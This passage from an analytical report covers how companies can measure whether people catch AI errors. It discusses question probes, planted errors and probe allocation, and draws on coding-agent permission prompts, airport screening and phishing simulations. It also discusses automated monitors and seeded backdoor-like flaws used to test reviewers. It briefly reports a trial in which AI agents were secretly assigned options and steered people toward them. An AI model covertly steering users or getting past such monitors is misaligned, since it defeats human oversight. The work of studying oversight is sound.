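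This confidence had some basis on average, since about 80 per cent of the work participants handed in was correct if they had repaired all the visible failures. But their confidence hardly fell when the work was wrong. The share who fixed the defect ranged from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the easiest, while average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50. A company that used these ratings to choose which code to inspect again would have missed most of the defects.

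Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were somewhat more useful. They averaged 4.14 when participants caught the silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. But people who generally rated themselves higher did not check more than people who rated themselves lower, so the ratings can't be used to compare employees. Participants also gave the ratings after finishing the task, so finding the bug may have made them feel more thorough.

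Time spent on a task is also an uncertain sign of whether participants recognised the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but the longer figure includes the time they spent fixing it. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish the two outcomes, and eye movements did not do so reliably.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

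| Stage | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Most people therefore did check, but their checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code, were often too general to expose the problem.

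Between the third and fourth tasks, participants saw how well their first three solutions had worked. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They checked about as often as before but recognised the defect more often. Practice may explain part of the gain.

Visible failures had no overall effect on whether participants detected later silent defects, but their timing may have mattered. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

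The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and at least one participant said the work felt low-stakes. The 39 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how many defects professional developers catch. The weak link between confidence and detection is more likely to apply elsewhere, because it is consistent with the older research on self-ratings.

### Replacing questions about diligence

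In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participant could have truthfully answered yes to "Did you check this?", but at least 37 of those checks left the defect in the code. The question measures what users believe about their oversight, so a truthful yes doesn't show that the check was effective.

Surveys of checking habits have the same weakness. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 63 per cent of developers said they compared an agent's code with the requirements, and 56 per cent said they inspected the changes. Only 7 per cent said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-generated code in roughly the same way as other pull requests. These answers may all be true, but 51 per cent also said they found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

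Users can also count the agent's checking as their own. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use GitHub Copilot on unfamiliar code, and recorded separately whether they asked the agent to verify its work and whether they tested it themselves. The groups that asked for verification most often spent the least time on their own tests. The sample is far too small to generalise from, but the result shows why the product shouldn't accept "I had it checked" as evidence that the user checked the work personally.

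A better question has a checkable answer. For the function that ignored refunds, the product could have the user predict what the code will return for a £50 charge and a £50 refund, and then run the code. A user who answers "zero" believes the code handles refunds. The code returns £50, which shows that she is wrong and that the code has a defect.

Probes can also cover what users know about tests. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. Asking "Which of these requirements do the tests leave out?" would reveal that mistake, but asking whether the tests passed would not.

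Mitchell and colleagues propose asking users at high-stakes moments, "What assumption does this approval rest on?" The question is meant to make people think, and it may do so, but a company can't score the answers without deciding what counts as a good one. For insurance claims, a question with a definite answer would be "Does this recommendation assume that the policy was active on 3 March?" Mitchell and colleagues have not tested their questions.

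### Attention, recall and learned answers

Asking users about something draws their attention to it. A handler who has to name the source of a repair estimate on Monday will probably look at the sources on Tuesday. This may improve her work, but her answers will then be weaker evidence of how she handles things the product never asks about. Asking only after she has made a decision keeps the question from affecting that decision, but it can still affect later ones.

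*Looks Fine to Me* contains hints of this effect. After learning they had failed a task, one participant suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly in the second half. The studies of SAGAT and SPAM don't show how large the effect is, because they tested for harm to performance or workload, not for a lasting change in habits. A company could measure it by withholding probes from a random group of handlers for several months, then comparing the two groups' catch rates through blind review.

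A more basic objection is that users can recall a fact and still miss an error. A handler may know that an estimate came from the plumber's invoice but not notice that the invoice is for another address. In five of the silent-defect tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but failed to see what it meant. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

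Qiao and colleagues graded ten developers' explanations against the code each had written with the agent's help. Understanding matched performance for eight of them. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, and the other explained it well but passed few tests.

A company can't use scores on these probes to calculate what share of the AI's errors its users catch. Wrong answers are more informative than right ones. A programmer who doesn't know which files the agent changed can hardly have reviewed them properly, but a programmer can know which files changed and still have reviewed them badly.

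Users will also learn which questions to expect. If the product always asks about the source, handlers will glance at the source and ignore the rest. Moens and colleagues note that good probes require a detailed analysis of the task and are harder to reuse than self-rating scales. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, a good probe should be relevant, clear, objective and easy to mark right or wrong.

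Rotating the questions makes them harder to anticipate. A template such as "Which of these files did the agent edit?" has a new answer each time, but the topic also has to vary. Moens and colleagues report that covering a wide range of relevant topics at random times makes SAGAT less prone to bias. That evidence comes mostly from simulations, where people don't answer the same kinds of question every week for a year.

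One-tap answers keep the burden low but let users guess. With four options, someone who knows nothing will be right 25 per cent of the time. If $s$ is the share of right answers and users who don't know pick at random, the share who do know is

$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

A team that gets 70 per cent right therefore knows the answer about 60 per cent of the time. A "don't know" option would reduce guessing if choosing it has no consequences for the user. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* used multiple-choice questions but allowed minutes to answer them, so it doesn't show how much a question answered with a single tap can measure during ordinary work.

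## Probes that plant a known error

A planted-error probe shows users an output that the company already knows to be wrong, so it can measure how many of the AI's errors they catch, which question probes can't do. Schwaninger and Wales, who study airport baggage screening, trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

### Planting an error step by step

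| Step | Claims recommendation | Coding agent's permission prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a realistic error | "Pay", although the plumber's invoice is for another address | A command that deletes files outside the project |
| Rate its difficulty | Three of five specialists find the error in the file | Four of five programmers see the danger |
| Insert it where it cannot take effect | A copy of a closed claim with no link to the payment system | A change to the prompt's text only, so that approving it runs nothing |
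| Record the response | Pay, refer or amend, and what the handler thought was wrong | Approve or reject, and why |
| Reveal it at once | A message points out the address | A message explains that the command never ran |
| Remove it from all records | Payment totals, acceptance rates, training data | Session history, approval rates, training data |

The best planted errors copy mistakes the AI has made. But the company knows only about mistakes that somebody found, which are probably easier to spot than the ones nobody noticed. Blind reviews of accepted outputs reveal some of the harder ones, so the company should copy those too.

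The specialists who rate an error should work through the file without knowing what is wrong with it. If none of them finds the error, the file probably doesn't contain enough evidence to reveal it, and a handler who misses it has done nothing wrong. If all of them find it within seconds, it tests only whether the handler looked at the file. That is still useful to know, but the company should report the result separately from results for subtler errors.

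A planted error can do harm even when the payment is blocked. A handler who sees a false recommendation to refer a real claim may phone the policyholder and ask awkward questions. Using closed or invented claims avoids this. A programmer may copy a planted command into another window and run it there, so the command itself should be harmless.

A user can reject a wrong recommendation without noticing the planted error. For example, the handler might refer the claim because a signature is missing and never see the wrong address. To check for this, the product can prompt her to say what is wrong after she rejects the output and before it reveals the error.

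The product has to reveal the planted error at once because users act on what they find. Otherwise, a handler who catches the error may report a fault or start an investigation, and one who misses it may remember the claim as honest. If the company planted the error in a live case, the product should then show the genuine output so that the handler can decide again.

Removing planted errors from the log is tedious but necessary, and the probe results belong in a separate file. A planted error left in the log would count as a mistake by the AI, and a company that retrained its model on overrides would be correcting a mistake the model never made.

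### The number missing from the logs

Planted errors supply one of the two unknowns in the acceptance equation, the catch rate. If the company plants 100 errors in each team's work, Team A will catch about 50 and Team B about seven, and the company will know this without waiting a year for outcomes. If it also has an audited estimate of the AI's accuracy $q$ and the acceptance rate $A$ for ordinary outputs, it can work out the false rejection rate:

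$$f = \frac{(1-A) - (1-q)\,c}{q}$$

For Team A, this is (0.07 − 0.10 × 0.50) ÷ 0.90, or 2.2 per cent.

The calculation works only if users catch planted errors about as often as real ones. The company can partly check this against its logs. Given their acceptance rate, Teams A and B can have caught at most 70 per cent of real errors. If either team caught 85 per cent of the planted errors, those errors must have been easier to catch than real ones, or users must have learned to recognise them.

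The measured catch rate also depends on the mix of easy and hard errors planted. Suppose handlers catch 80 per cent of easy errors and 20 per cent of hard ones. If the company plants equal numbers of each, it will measure a catch rate of 50 per cent. But if only a quarter of the AI's real errors are easy, the true rate is 35 per cent. The company should weight its results to match the mix of easy and hard errors that its audits find.

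### One dangerous command among the permission prompts

Anthropic used a planted error to test how well people review a coding agent's actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, which ran in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

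The testers rejected the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, its automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Its published figures are enough to fill in the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
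| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six, or about 5 per cent, of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Adding their review to the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, so the testers were a poor backup in this study.

Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17 per cent early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people and don't track anyone's attention over time. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when to plant the command. Still, the decline fits an older study of airport screeners, described in CASRA (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for aviation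 security. When the workload was high, the screeners' detection of planted images began to fall after ten minutes, and then fell faster as the shift went on.

Because each person received only one probe, the study also can't show whether the 143 successes came from a careful minority or from people who happened to be looking at the right moment. The two explanations would call for different remedies. A company could tell them apart by testing the same people repeatedly.

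The testers had no codebase of their own at risk. A developer whose command could wipe her employer's database has more reason to read it, which suggests that 13.6 per cent is too low for real work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, both of which should have made it easier to catch. It is hard to say whether the rate in real work would be higher or lower.

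Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so the catch rate alone doesn't show how well they could tell harmful commands from harmless ones. If they rejected 3 per cent of harmless commands, the rate at which Claude Code users reject prompts in general, their $d'$ would be about 0.8. If they rejected 13.6 per cent, the same as their catch rate, it would be zero. The same figure is missing for auto mode, so the comparison between the testers and auto mode is incomplete.

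Anthropic's commercial interest in auto mode is another reason for caution. The article that reports the experiment also compares real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This difference is consistent with the experiment's result, but users in the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

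The experiment is good evidence that people who approve a long run of routine prompts can miss most of the dangerous ones, even obvious ones. I would not apply the 13.6 per cent figure to another team without repeating the test there.

### Weapons on the X-ray screen

Airports have much more experience with planting errors. In threat image projection, software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the software added the item. If it did, she examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, somebody searches the bag. Screeners know the system tests them, and the European Union requires extra training for those who score below a threshold.

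Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The airport planted images in roughly 2.9 per cent of bags. It also sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items, and these covert tests show whether success with planted images carries over to real items.

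Screeners' performance on planted images predicts their performance on real items to some extent. Screeners caught the real item in 79 per cent of the covert tests, and a screener one standard deviation above average on planted images had about 1.5 times the average screener's odds of catching it. But screeners caught planted images more often than real items, so a screener who catches 90 per cent of planted images will probably catch a smaller share of real threats.

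Difficulty had a larger effect than the screener's score. The airport's quality control team rated the complexity of each covert test on three levels. Buser and colleagues' statistical model implies that an average screener at the baseline checkpoint would catch a hidden gun in about 82 per cent of the easiest tests, 61 per cent of the middle ones and 35 per cent of the hardest. These differences may be exaggerated, because the team reviewed its ratings after it knew each test's result, and people who know that a screener missed a gun may well decide that it was hard to see. A company should settle its difficulty ratings before it plants any errors.

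*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) lists four things that affect how hard a threat item is to spot in a bag: the item itself, the angle it appears from, the objects overlapping it and the clutter around it. All but the angle have rough equivalents in a claims file, where a wrong address is harder to notice in an unfamiliar type of document, under a stamp or among forty other pages.

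The average score on planted images rose over the four years to above 90 per cent. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. Each of the airport's two types of X-ray machine had a library of about 1,000 images, which showed each item from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10 per cent of them a year. Over the four years, a screener who saw the average number of planted images would have seen about 2,760, more than the two libraries combined held at any one time.

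High scores also make the test less useful for comparing people, because when nearly everyone catches nearly everything, the remaining differences are mostly due to chance. The number of images each screener needed for a minimally reliable score rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90 per cent.

Some planted images also look wrong. Screeners at one airport judged about a third of them unrealistic. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes flaws such as a weapon seeming to pass through the heel of a shoe, or floating at an angle above neatly packed belongings. The equivalent in a claims office would be a planted file with a policy number in last year's format. A handler who spots the number will reject the claim without assessing the recommendation.

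The people running a test can also spoil it. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* (2019), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, compared two sets of covert tests by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees airport screening. Detection rates at checkpoints were higher when local airport staff ran the tests than when outsiders ran the same scenarios. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognised a test because officials always used the same bag. GAO had reported in 2016 that an independent contractor's tests also suggested that TSA's figures overstated screeners' performance.

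Under a related requirement, clinical laboratories in the United States must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients or face sanctions, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Staff cannot copy a result they have not been given, but they may still take special care if they know which sample is the test. To measure ordinary work, the laboratory would also have to disguise the sample as a patient's.

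### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Airports plant weapons partly to counteract it, because a screener may otherwise work for years without seeing a real bomb. Planting errors therefore helps people catch errors as well as measuring whether they do, because it makes errors less rare.

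Signal detection theory shows how this can happen without any change in skill. If $L$ and $M$ are again the user's costs of accepting a wrong output and rejecting a correct one, she keeps her expected cost as low as possible by setting her threshold at

$$b = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{q\,M}{(1-q)\,L}\right)$$

The more accurate the AI, the higher the threshold, and the more suspicious an output has to look before she rejects it. Suppose her $d'$ is 2.0 and accepting a wrong output costs her three times as much as rejecting a correct one. One in 100 of the AI's outputs is wrong, and the company then plants enough errors to make it four in 100:

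| Wrong outputs per 100 | Threshold $b$ | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, all real | 1.75 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 4, mostly planted | 1.04 | 48% | 2.1% |

The company would measure a catch rate of 48 per cent, up from 23 per cent before it started planting errors. If it stopped planting them, the rate would presumably fall back towards 23 per cent. Real users learn from experience how often a careful look is worthwhile, even though they don't calculate thresholds.

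While the probes continue, the user catches more of the real errors too, but she also rejects more correct outputs. In 1,000 genuine outputs, ten of them wrong, she would catch about five errors instead of two and reject about 20 correct outputs instead of three. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an error costs the company.

A company that wants to know the catch rate under ordinary conditions should therefore keep planted errors rare. Anthropic planted only one command per session, which had this advantage. The company can also give one random group of users more planted errors than another and use blind reviews to compare how many real errors each group catches. If the group with more probes catches more real errors, the probes are changing the behaviour they are meant to measure.

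Buser and colleagues warn that the reveal can itself mislead screeners, who may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no planted item. In a claims office, a handler might flag a suspicious recommendation, see no message about a test and conclude that the claim is fine. The product should tell her that her objection concerns a real claim and still needs an answer.

### What phishing simulations teach

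The most familiar planted error at work is the simulated phishing email. The employer sends staff an imitation scam email, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining the mistake. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 17 such campaigns at a US university, with 192,840 emails sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020.

Staff clicked on 12.47 per cent of the messages and reported 5.62 per cent, so at least 82 per cent of the messages produced neither response. The university can't tell how many of those recipients recognised the fraud. Many never opened the email, since recipients opened only 35 per cent of messages in the campaigns that tracked opening. For the same reason, a product that plants errors should count a catch only when the user rejects or corrects the output, and should count outputs the user never looked at separately.

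Teaching employees a lesson immediately after they click on a message may make them more likely to click again, even though immediate feedback seems an ideal way to teach. Employees who clicked on one message clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who hadn't clicked. Much of that gap exists because some people click more than others regardless of training. After adjusting for these differences and for each person's history, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

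They suggest that a harmless failure may embolden people, since an employee who clicks only has to read a page or close it. Consistent with this, employees who engaged with the page were more likely to repeat the mistake than those who closed it. But everyone who clicked got a page, so the study can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of clicking without consequences.

The increase seemed to depend on the page's design. Pages that explained how the message had exploited emotions or mental shortcuts, or that encouraged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed it. Pages that marked the clues on a copy of the email made it slightly larger. But each campaign had its own email and page, so these comparisons rest on at most 17 pages and may partly reflect differences between the emails. Repeat clicking was more common when successive emails used similar tricks.

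Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, reached a similar conclusion in a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at one company. Training pages shown after a mistake did not make employees more resilient and could make them more susceptible. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) reviews smaller and older studies, which had mixed results. In one with 892 participants, an institution's training had no effect over ten days but helped over 63.

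If fewer staff click on December's simulated phishing email than on January's, staff may have learned something, or December's email may have been less convincing. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) recorded features of each email in a year-long simulation, including whether it was personalised, urgent or apparently from inside the company, and ranked the emails by how often they succeeded. A company could rank its planted errors in the same way, provided it gives each one to a random selection of users.

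Immediate feedback is still necessary, because users have to know which outputs were false. But a handler who misses a planted error and reads the explanation may miss the next one too, so the insurer should test her again with a different kind of error of similar difficulty.

### An accidental test in child welfare

A technical fault once created a similar test. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that gave cases a risk score from 1 to 20, to help staff decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed some scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the call workers' decisions.

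Workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. The investigations supported their choices, because social workers then provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

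The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. The tool marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. Workers overrode 43 per cent of the mistaken marks, only nine percentage points more than the 34 per cent they overrode among all marked cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers could correct the scores because they still saw the original records, including family history that the tool had miscounted, and had made these decisions for years without a score. Both advantages limit how far the result applies, since errors may be harder to correct when an AI has the right facts but draws the wrong conclusion, or when staff have never worked without it. The recalculated scores were only the predictions the model was intended to make, so they don't establish which children were really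 at risk.

Nobody could have planted these errors, because a false score might have left a child in danger. Invented cases would avoid that danger, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real one. Blind reviews of past decisions may provide better evidence in work like this.

### Seeded flaws at AI companies

AI companies now use agents for much of their research, and other AI systems check most of what the agents do. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed two tests for reporting how well people catch the problems those checks miss. In the first, the company plants flaws across its agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and reports the share that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. In the second, it plants flawed proposals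 for major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, and reports the share that people override.

Companies already test their automated monitors this way. Apollo Research planted attacks in records of real coding work to test Anthropic's auto mode, and the share of attacks that the check missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent after improvements. According to Pistillo and colleagues, no company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

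The first proposal could produce a reassuring miss rate that reveals almost nothing about how well people review transcripts. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Suppose the company plants 1,000 flaws and the monitors flag 900. If people picked flagged transcripts at random, they would see fewer than one of the 900 on average, so the combined miss rate for monitors and reviewers would be about 10 per cent however carefully people read. In practice, automated filters choose the 50 and may favour serious cases. To measure the reviewers, the company should also plant flaws among the transcripts they read and report their catch rate separately.

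The second proposal needs to include sound AI proposals as well as flawed ones, so that it also measures false rejections. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each person's AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. This shows how closely people can follow an agent's advice, but we can't tell how often the agent misled them without knowing what they would have chosen alone.

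Pistillo and colleagues also caution that seeded tests probably overstate how many flaws people detect in real work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. They cite GAO's findings about airport screeners as evidence. This makes bad results more informative than good ones. If reviewers miss 40 per cent of realistic planted flaws while half expecting a test, they probably miss at least that share when they aren't expecting one. If they miss only 5 per cent, the company still has to find out whether they did well only because they suspected a test.

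## Choosing how many probes to run and where the stakes justify them

An expert has to write each planted error, a user spends several minutes dealing with it, and frequent planting changes how users behave. A company can therefore run only a few probes and has to choose which decisions to test. The figure it most needs is how much it loses to errors that nobody notices, so it can start from there.

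### The expected loss from unnoticed errors

The company first sorts its decisions into classes, such as large and small claims. In each class, let $N$ be the number of decisions in a week, $e$ the share of AI outputs that are wrong, $L$ the loss when a wrong output gets through, and $c$ the catch rate. Then

$$\text{Expected loss} = \sum_{\text{classes}} N \times e \times L \times (1-c)$$

Here $L$ is the loss to the company and its customers, not the handler's own cost as in the earlier formulas. Suppose the claims office handles 1,000 claims a week, with these (invented) figures:

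| Class | $N$ | $e$ | $L$ | $c$ | Expected loss per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large claims | 50 | 10% | £20,000 | 50% | £50,000 |
| Small claims | 950 | 10% | £200 | 50% | £9,500 |

Large claims make up 5 per cent of the work but 84 per cent of the loss. $N$ comes from the logs, $e$ from audits and $c$ from planted errors, but somebody has to estimate $L$.

The formula covers only overreliance. To measure the cost of underreliance, the company needs a similar calculation using the number of correct outputs, the false rejection rate and the cost of a needless investigation.

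### Estimating the loss from one missed error

A rough value of $L$ is enough, and three questions will produce one. How much money does one case involve? How many cases does one error reach? What share of the loss could the company not recover after discovering the error? Multiplying the three answers gives $L$ in pounds:

| Decision | Money per case | Cases reached | Share not recoverable | $L$ |
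|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a small claim | £250 | 1 | 80% | £200 |
| Pay a large claim | £25,000 | 1 | 80% | £20,000 |
| Approve an agent's change to the payment rules | £250 | 400 | 20% | £20,000 |

The change to the payment rules matters as much as a large claim, although each payment it affects is small and the company can recover most of the money.

Many companies would find it easier to score risk from 1 to 10. Anthropic had Claude do this for 998,481 actions by agents its customers had built. Similar actions were grouped, and the average score was 1.7 for sending meeting reminders, 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications and 4.4 for retrieving patients' medical records. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible. Claude could not see what happened outside the exchange, and Anthropic believes many of the riskiest actions were tests.

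Such scores are useful for sorting decisions into classes, but they shouldn't be used in the formula. An action that scores 4 may be a thousand times as costly as one that scores 2, not just twice as costly. Some harms are also hard to price. A hospital that doesn't want to put a price on a missed diagnosis can give diagnostic decisions a fixed number of probes and use the formula for the rest.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose measures for AI companies, including a survey of how AI contributes to high-stakes decisions. They rate the survey's feasibility as low to moderate, partly because each company would first have to define which decisions are high-stakes. Companies should do this before seeing any probe results, or managers may be tempted to reclassify the decisions on which their teams did badly.

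The company should then check whether other plausible values of $L$ would change the ranking. In the claims office, $N \times L$ is £1,000,000 for large claims and £190,000 for small ones. If the true loss is half the estimate for large claims and double the estimate for small ones, the totals become £500,000 and £380,000, and large claims still come first. If both estimates are off by the same factor in those directions, small claims come first once that factor exceeds about 2.3.

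With more than a few classes, it is easier to vary all the values at random and count how often the ranking stays the same. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a method of choosing which AI answers people should review first. The method depends on guesses, from 0 to 1, about how easily a reviewer could correct each type of error, and they changed those guesses at random 1,000 times. The method beat a ranking by risk alone in every trial when the guesses moved by up to 0.1, in 94.3 per cent of trials at up to 0.2, and in 84.3 per cent at up to 0.3. If an insurer's ranking is much more fragile than that, it should look up what past errors cost before it plants any errors.

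### Dividing twenty probes between two classes

Write $W$ for $N \times e \times L$, which is what the company would lose in a class if users caught nothing. This is £100,000 a week for large claims and £19,000 for small ones. The estimated loss is the sum of $W(1-c)$, so any error in the measured catch rate is multiplied by $W$. A catch rate measured with $n$ probes has a variance of $c(1-c)/n$, which makes the variance of the estimated loss

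$$\sum_{\text{classes}} \frac{W^2\,c(1-c)}{n}$$

One more probe in a class reduces this by about $W^2c(1-c)/n^2$. If that reduction is larger in one class than in another, moving a probe to the first class improves the estimate. The best division is therefore the one where the reduction is the same in every class, which happens when

$$n \;\propto\; N \times e \times L \times \sqrt{c(1-c)}$$

This is a version of Neyman allocation, a standard rule in survey sampling. *TS-Neyman* (2026) states the usual form, in which the number sampled from each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation within it.

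When $e$ and $c$ are the same for both classes, only $N \times L$ matters. Large claims get 1,000,000 ÷ 1,190,000 of the 20 probes, or about 17, and small claims get three. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, shows what this achieves:

| How the company divides 20 probes | Large claims | Small claims | Standard error of the weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
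| By number of claims | 1 | 19 | £50,000 |
| Equally | 10 | 10 | £16,100 |
| By the formula | 17 | 3 | £13,300 |

Dividing the probes in proportion to the number of claims makes the estimate almost useless, since the loss being estimated is only £59,500. An equal split is only moderately worse than the formula, so a company can use rough values of $L$ without making the estimate much worse.

Studies of human review have found similarly modest gains from fine-tuning the allocation. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, tested a rule of this kind on a survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, where human answers corrected an AI's predictions. The rule matched the accuracy of an equal division with at most 4.5 per cent fewer human answers. Gains were larger in constructed scenarios where importance, cost and difficulty all varied, and errors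 fell by up to 40 per cent. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculated that sampling two groups at different rates could reduce human reviews by up to 12.9 per cent. The insurer can expect a larger gain than in the survey, because claims that differ a hundredfold in value are closer to the constructed scenarios.

Ye and colleagues also adjust for cost by dividing each group's share by the square root of the cost of one observation. Suppose a planted error takes 20 minutes of staff time in a large claim and five in a small one. The original split of 17 errors in large claims and three in small ones would take 355 minutes. The adjusted split is 16 and six, which would take 350 minutes.

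The formula needs a value for the catch rate, which is what the probes are supposed to measure. A manager who is sure that handlers catch 99 per cent of errors in large claims would cut the probes there from 17 to ten, and so collect less evidence about whether she is right. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes a similar case. Almost perfect automatic scores for one group of answers implied that there was little left to learn, so the rule cut that group from 25 human labels to five, but human verdicts on it still varied a good deal. A safer approach is to assume a catch rate of 50 per cent everywhere at first, set a minimum number of probes for each class, and revise how the probes are divided once there are results.

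More probes also can't make up for a poor estimate of the error rate, $e$. If an audit of 100 large claims finds ten wrong recommendations, the estimate of $e$ has a standard error of three percentage points, or 30 per cent of its value. With 17 probes, the estimated share of errors missed has a standard error of 24 per cent of its value, so the company would learn more by auditing more claims than by planting more errors.

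These studies allocated human labels and reviews. Using the rule to allocate planted errors is a design proposal, and no published study appears to have tested it in a working product.

### Keeping planted errors rare

If the company ran the split of 17 and three in a single week, the measured catch rate would be too high. Large claims normally bring five wrong recommendations a week among 50. Adding 17 planted errors would make that 22 among 67, raising the share of wrong recommendations from 10 to 33 per cent. Handlers would soon notice, and people catch more errors when errors are common.

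The company therefore needs a cap on planted errors in each class. Airports usually add false weapons to between 1 and 4 per cent of bags, according to Buser and colleagues. A cap of 4 per cent would allow about two planted errors a week among the large claims, so collecting 17 would take nine weeks.

The company should run five probes a week, two on large claims and three on small ones, and combine the results across weeks. The standard error is £35,800 after one week and about £11,900 after nine. Using the rest of the weekly budget for another 15 probes on small claims would reduce the one-week figure only to £35,400, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the large claims.

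A cap based on the number of decisions allows too many planted errors when the AI is very accurate. If the AI's recommendation were wrong for only one large claim in 100, handlers would see one real error and four planted ones every two weeks. The company should then also compare the number of planted errors with the number of real ones, and rely mainly on blind audits if even one planted error a week would be too many.

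Combining weeks also assumes that the catch rate stays the same. If the company replaces the AI in the fifth week, the earlier probes may copy mistakes that the new version no longer makes. The company should start a new count after a major change, even though its estimate will be less precise for a while.

### Weighting answers about real decisions

Question probes and audits use real outputs, so they don't add errors to the work. The company can use them much more often on large claims, but then it can't simply average the results.

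Suppose the product asks handlers which document a recommendation was based on. It asks about one large claim in two and one small claim in 50, with these (invented) results:

| Class | Claims | Chance of a question | Questions | Right answers | Each answer counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50 | 1 in 2 | 25 | 20 | 2 claims |
| Small | 950 | 1 in 50 | 19 | 9 | 50 claims |

Handlers answered 29 of the 44 questions correctly, or 66 per cent. But more than half the questions were about large claims, which are only 5 per cent of the work. As with the sampled overrides, the analyst has to weight the results, here by dividing each one by the probability that the product would select that decision:

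$$\text{Estimated total} = \sum_{\text{sampled decisions}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\pi_i$ is the selection probability. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952. The 20 right answers on large claims represent 40 claims, and the nine on small claims represent 450. Handlers therefore knew the source in about 490 of 1,000 claims, or 49 per cent.

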